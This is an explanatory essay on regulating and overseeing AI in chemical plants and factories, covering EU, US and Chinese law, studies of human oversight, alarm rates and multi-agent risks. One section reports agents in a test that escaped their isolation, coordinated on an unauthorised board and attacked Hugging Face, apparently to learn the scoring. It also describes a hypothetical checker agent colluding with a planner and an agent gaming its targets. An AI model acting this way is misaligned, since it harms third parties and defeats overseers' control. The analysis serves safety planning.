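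The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A machine with such components must also stay within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It is less clear how far these rules cover a model that stops learning before the manufacturer sells it.

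Freshfields and FEDIL include machinery among the products with the August 2028 deadline. However, the new regulation also amends the Machinery Regulation, and the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte lists machinery as a "special case". A robot manufacturer may therefore be unable to tell from the 2028 date alone which AI rules it has to follow, or when.

Even when all these rules apply, they will leave gaps. The Act does not list chemical works as critical infrastructure, although product law may cover their machines and safety components. An agent that buys window motors is unlikely to be high-risk, because a bad order does not directly endanger anyone. By contrast, software that assigns tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour is high-risk under the Act's employment rules. The law thus deals much more with danger to people and their rights than with dependence or fragile supply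 chains.

The United States mostly relies on older safety rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's standard for highly hazardous chemicals dates from 1992 and does not mention AI, but it requires companies to analyse hazards, retrain operators at least every three years, and review changes in technology before making them. A company that replaced a conventional controller with a learned one would have to do such a review. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not regulate the factories that use their models.

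China's best-known AI rules also have little to do with plant safety. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt companies that use the technology only internally. Its Work Safety Law is more relevant because it forbids businesses from shutting off or damaging alarms and protective equipment directly connected with safety, or falsifying their data. A manager who let an AI system switch off a gas alarm to avoid a stoppage could break this law, even though it was not written for AI.

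### Whether overseers catch errors

A legal duty to appoint an overseer does not ensure that the overseer will catch errors, and the AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that a person must catch. In a 2022 study of 41 policies on government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, much as plants already test a shut-off valve before relying on it.

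Experiments support part of this criticism. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better partner alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and people working with AI still did better on average than people alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better.

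AI has improved greatly since those experiments, so more industrial tasks may now be of the second kind. In such tasks, an engineer who overrides a very accurate model will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Average accuracy is still a poor measure of oversight in a hazardous plant, because an overseer who wrongly stops the process ten times and correctly stops it once may have prevented an explosion.

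A 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found one reason why people and AI work badly together. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both came partly from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to give each case either to a person or to the AI than to have a person decide with the AI's help. An operator who checks an AI's diagnosis against the same temperature sensor the AI used can also mistake related evidence for independent evidence. A second sensor would be a much better check.

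Overseers also need alarms that are usually right. CISA advises plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 checks a month, five of which involve a real fault. It detects 99% of the faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. Staff then receive about 105 alarms a month, and only about one in 21 is real. Someone who dismissed every alarm would be right about 95% of the time. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about one alarm in three real, which would probably help more than telling staff to be vigilant.

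Most of these studies took place in laboratories or medical settings, and few included the time pressure, teamwork and long quiet periods of a control room. Plants could get better evidence from their own simulators. They could have the AI give plausible but wrong advice in some exercises, without warning the crew, and record how many crews noticed and how long they took to make the process safe. If crews failed in half of these exercises, the plant should use 0.5 as the probability of operator failure in its safety calculation, instead of the customary 0.1. The calculated accident rate would then be five times as high, and managers could decide whether to improve training or add another layer of protection.

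### Agents that got round their isolation

AI developers face a similar problem when they assume that their agents are separate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), working together let them pursue goals they could not have achieved alone. METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

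The incident gives factories a reason to test whether their AI agents are isolated from each other rather than assume it. A company might use one agent to plan production and another to check the plan, and count them as two layers of protection. If the agents can exchange messages through a shared database, the checker may help the planner get its work approved. The agents in the incident also appeared interested in how they were scored, and a factory agent with an output target could similarly learn to meet that target without doing what managers want.

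The lesson of the incident applies most directly to agents in the business network that can run programs and use many other systems. It doesn't show that factory agents are likely to attack anyone, because the agents involved were working on hacking tasks and had the tools for them. The learning system in the Japanese distillation process had a much narrower job, and a controller that can only move a valve within fixed limits has no obvious way to organise with others. A spring-loaded relief valve also opens at its set pressure whatever messages agents exchange.

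A later assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training meant to give models the right aims.

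The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

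A factory manager cannot treat either review as proof that a model is safe to use. Both reviews assess catastrophic risk, and a model that poses almost none could still make expensive mistakes with chip orders every week. The reason for the October judgement also matters. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do certain things, the next model needs a new assessment, and a supplier may install that model in an update. The update would not affect a shut-off valve's ability to stop the flow of chemicals.

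### What plant safety cannot prevent

A safety instrumented system responds to temperatures and pressures, so it cannot detect that a plant has become dependent on one AI supplier. A chemical works could deservedly pass every safety inspection and go 30 years without an accident while its engineers forgot how to run it, its supplier tripled the price and its products stopped improving.

Safety systems can even turn a shared fault into a shortage. Suppose a faulty AI update makes 40 chemical plants overheat on the same morning, and all 40 safety systems correctly shut them down. Nobody is hurt, but carmakers may soon run out of paint, because the shutdowns that protect the plants also interrupt supply.

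Safety rules may also make some of the other problems worse. If every change to a learned controller needs months of testing, plants will try fewer improvements. If certification costs $10 million per product, a large supplier with 1,000 customers can cover it by charging each of them $10,000, while a new competitor with ten customers would have to charge each of them $1 million. These effects don't justify skipping the tests, but regulators could reduce them by letting companies share test results and requiring less evidence for changes that cannot affect safety.

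The limits of human oversight become clearer when AI agents deal with other companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. A carmaker whose own agents schedule its paint shop can change or stop all of them. If its agents trade with suppliers' agents on a platform with agreed rules, it can stop only its own and depends on the other members to follow the rules. If its agents deal with unknown agents on the open internet, no central authority governs them all.

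Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. For example, swings in orders can grow from one supplier to the next even if each supplier's agent stays within its spending limit. The members of a trading platform could agree to slow automatic ordering when total orders rise much faster than car sales, and to let a person at each company lift the restriction. To do this, they would need to share sales data, which a plant's own safety engineers have no authority to require.
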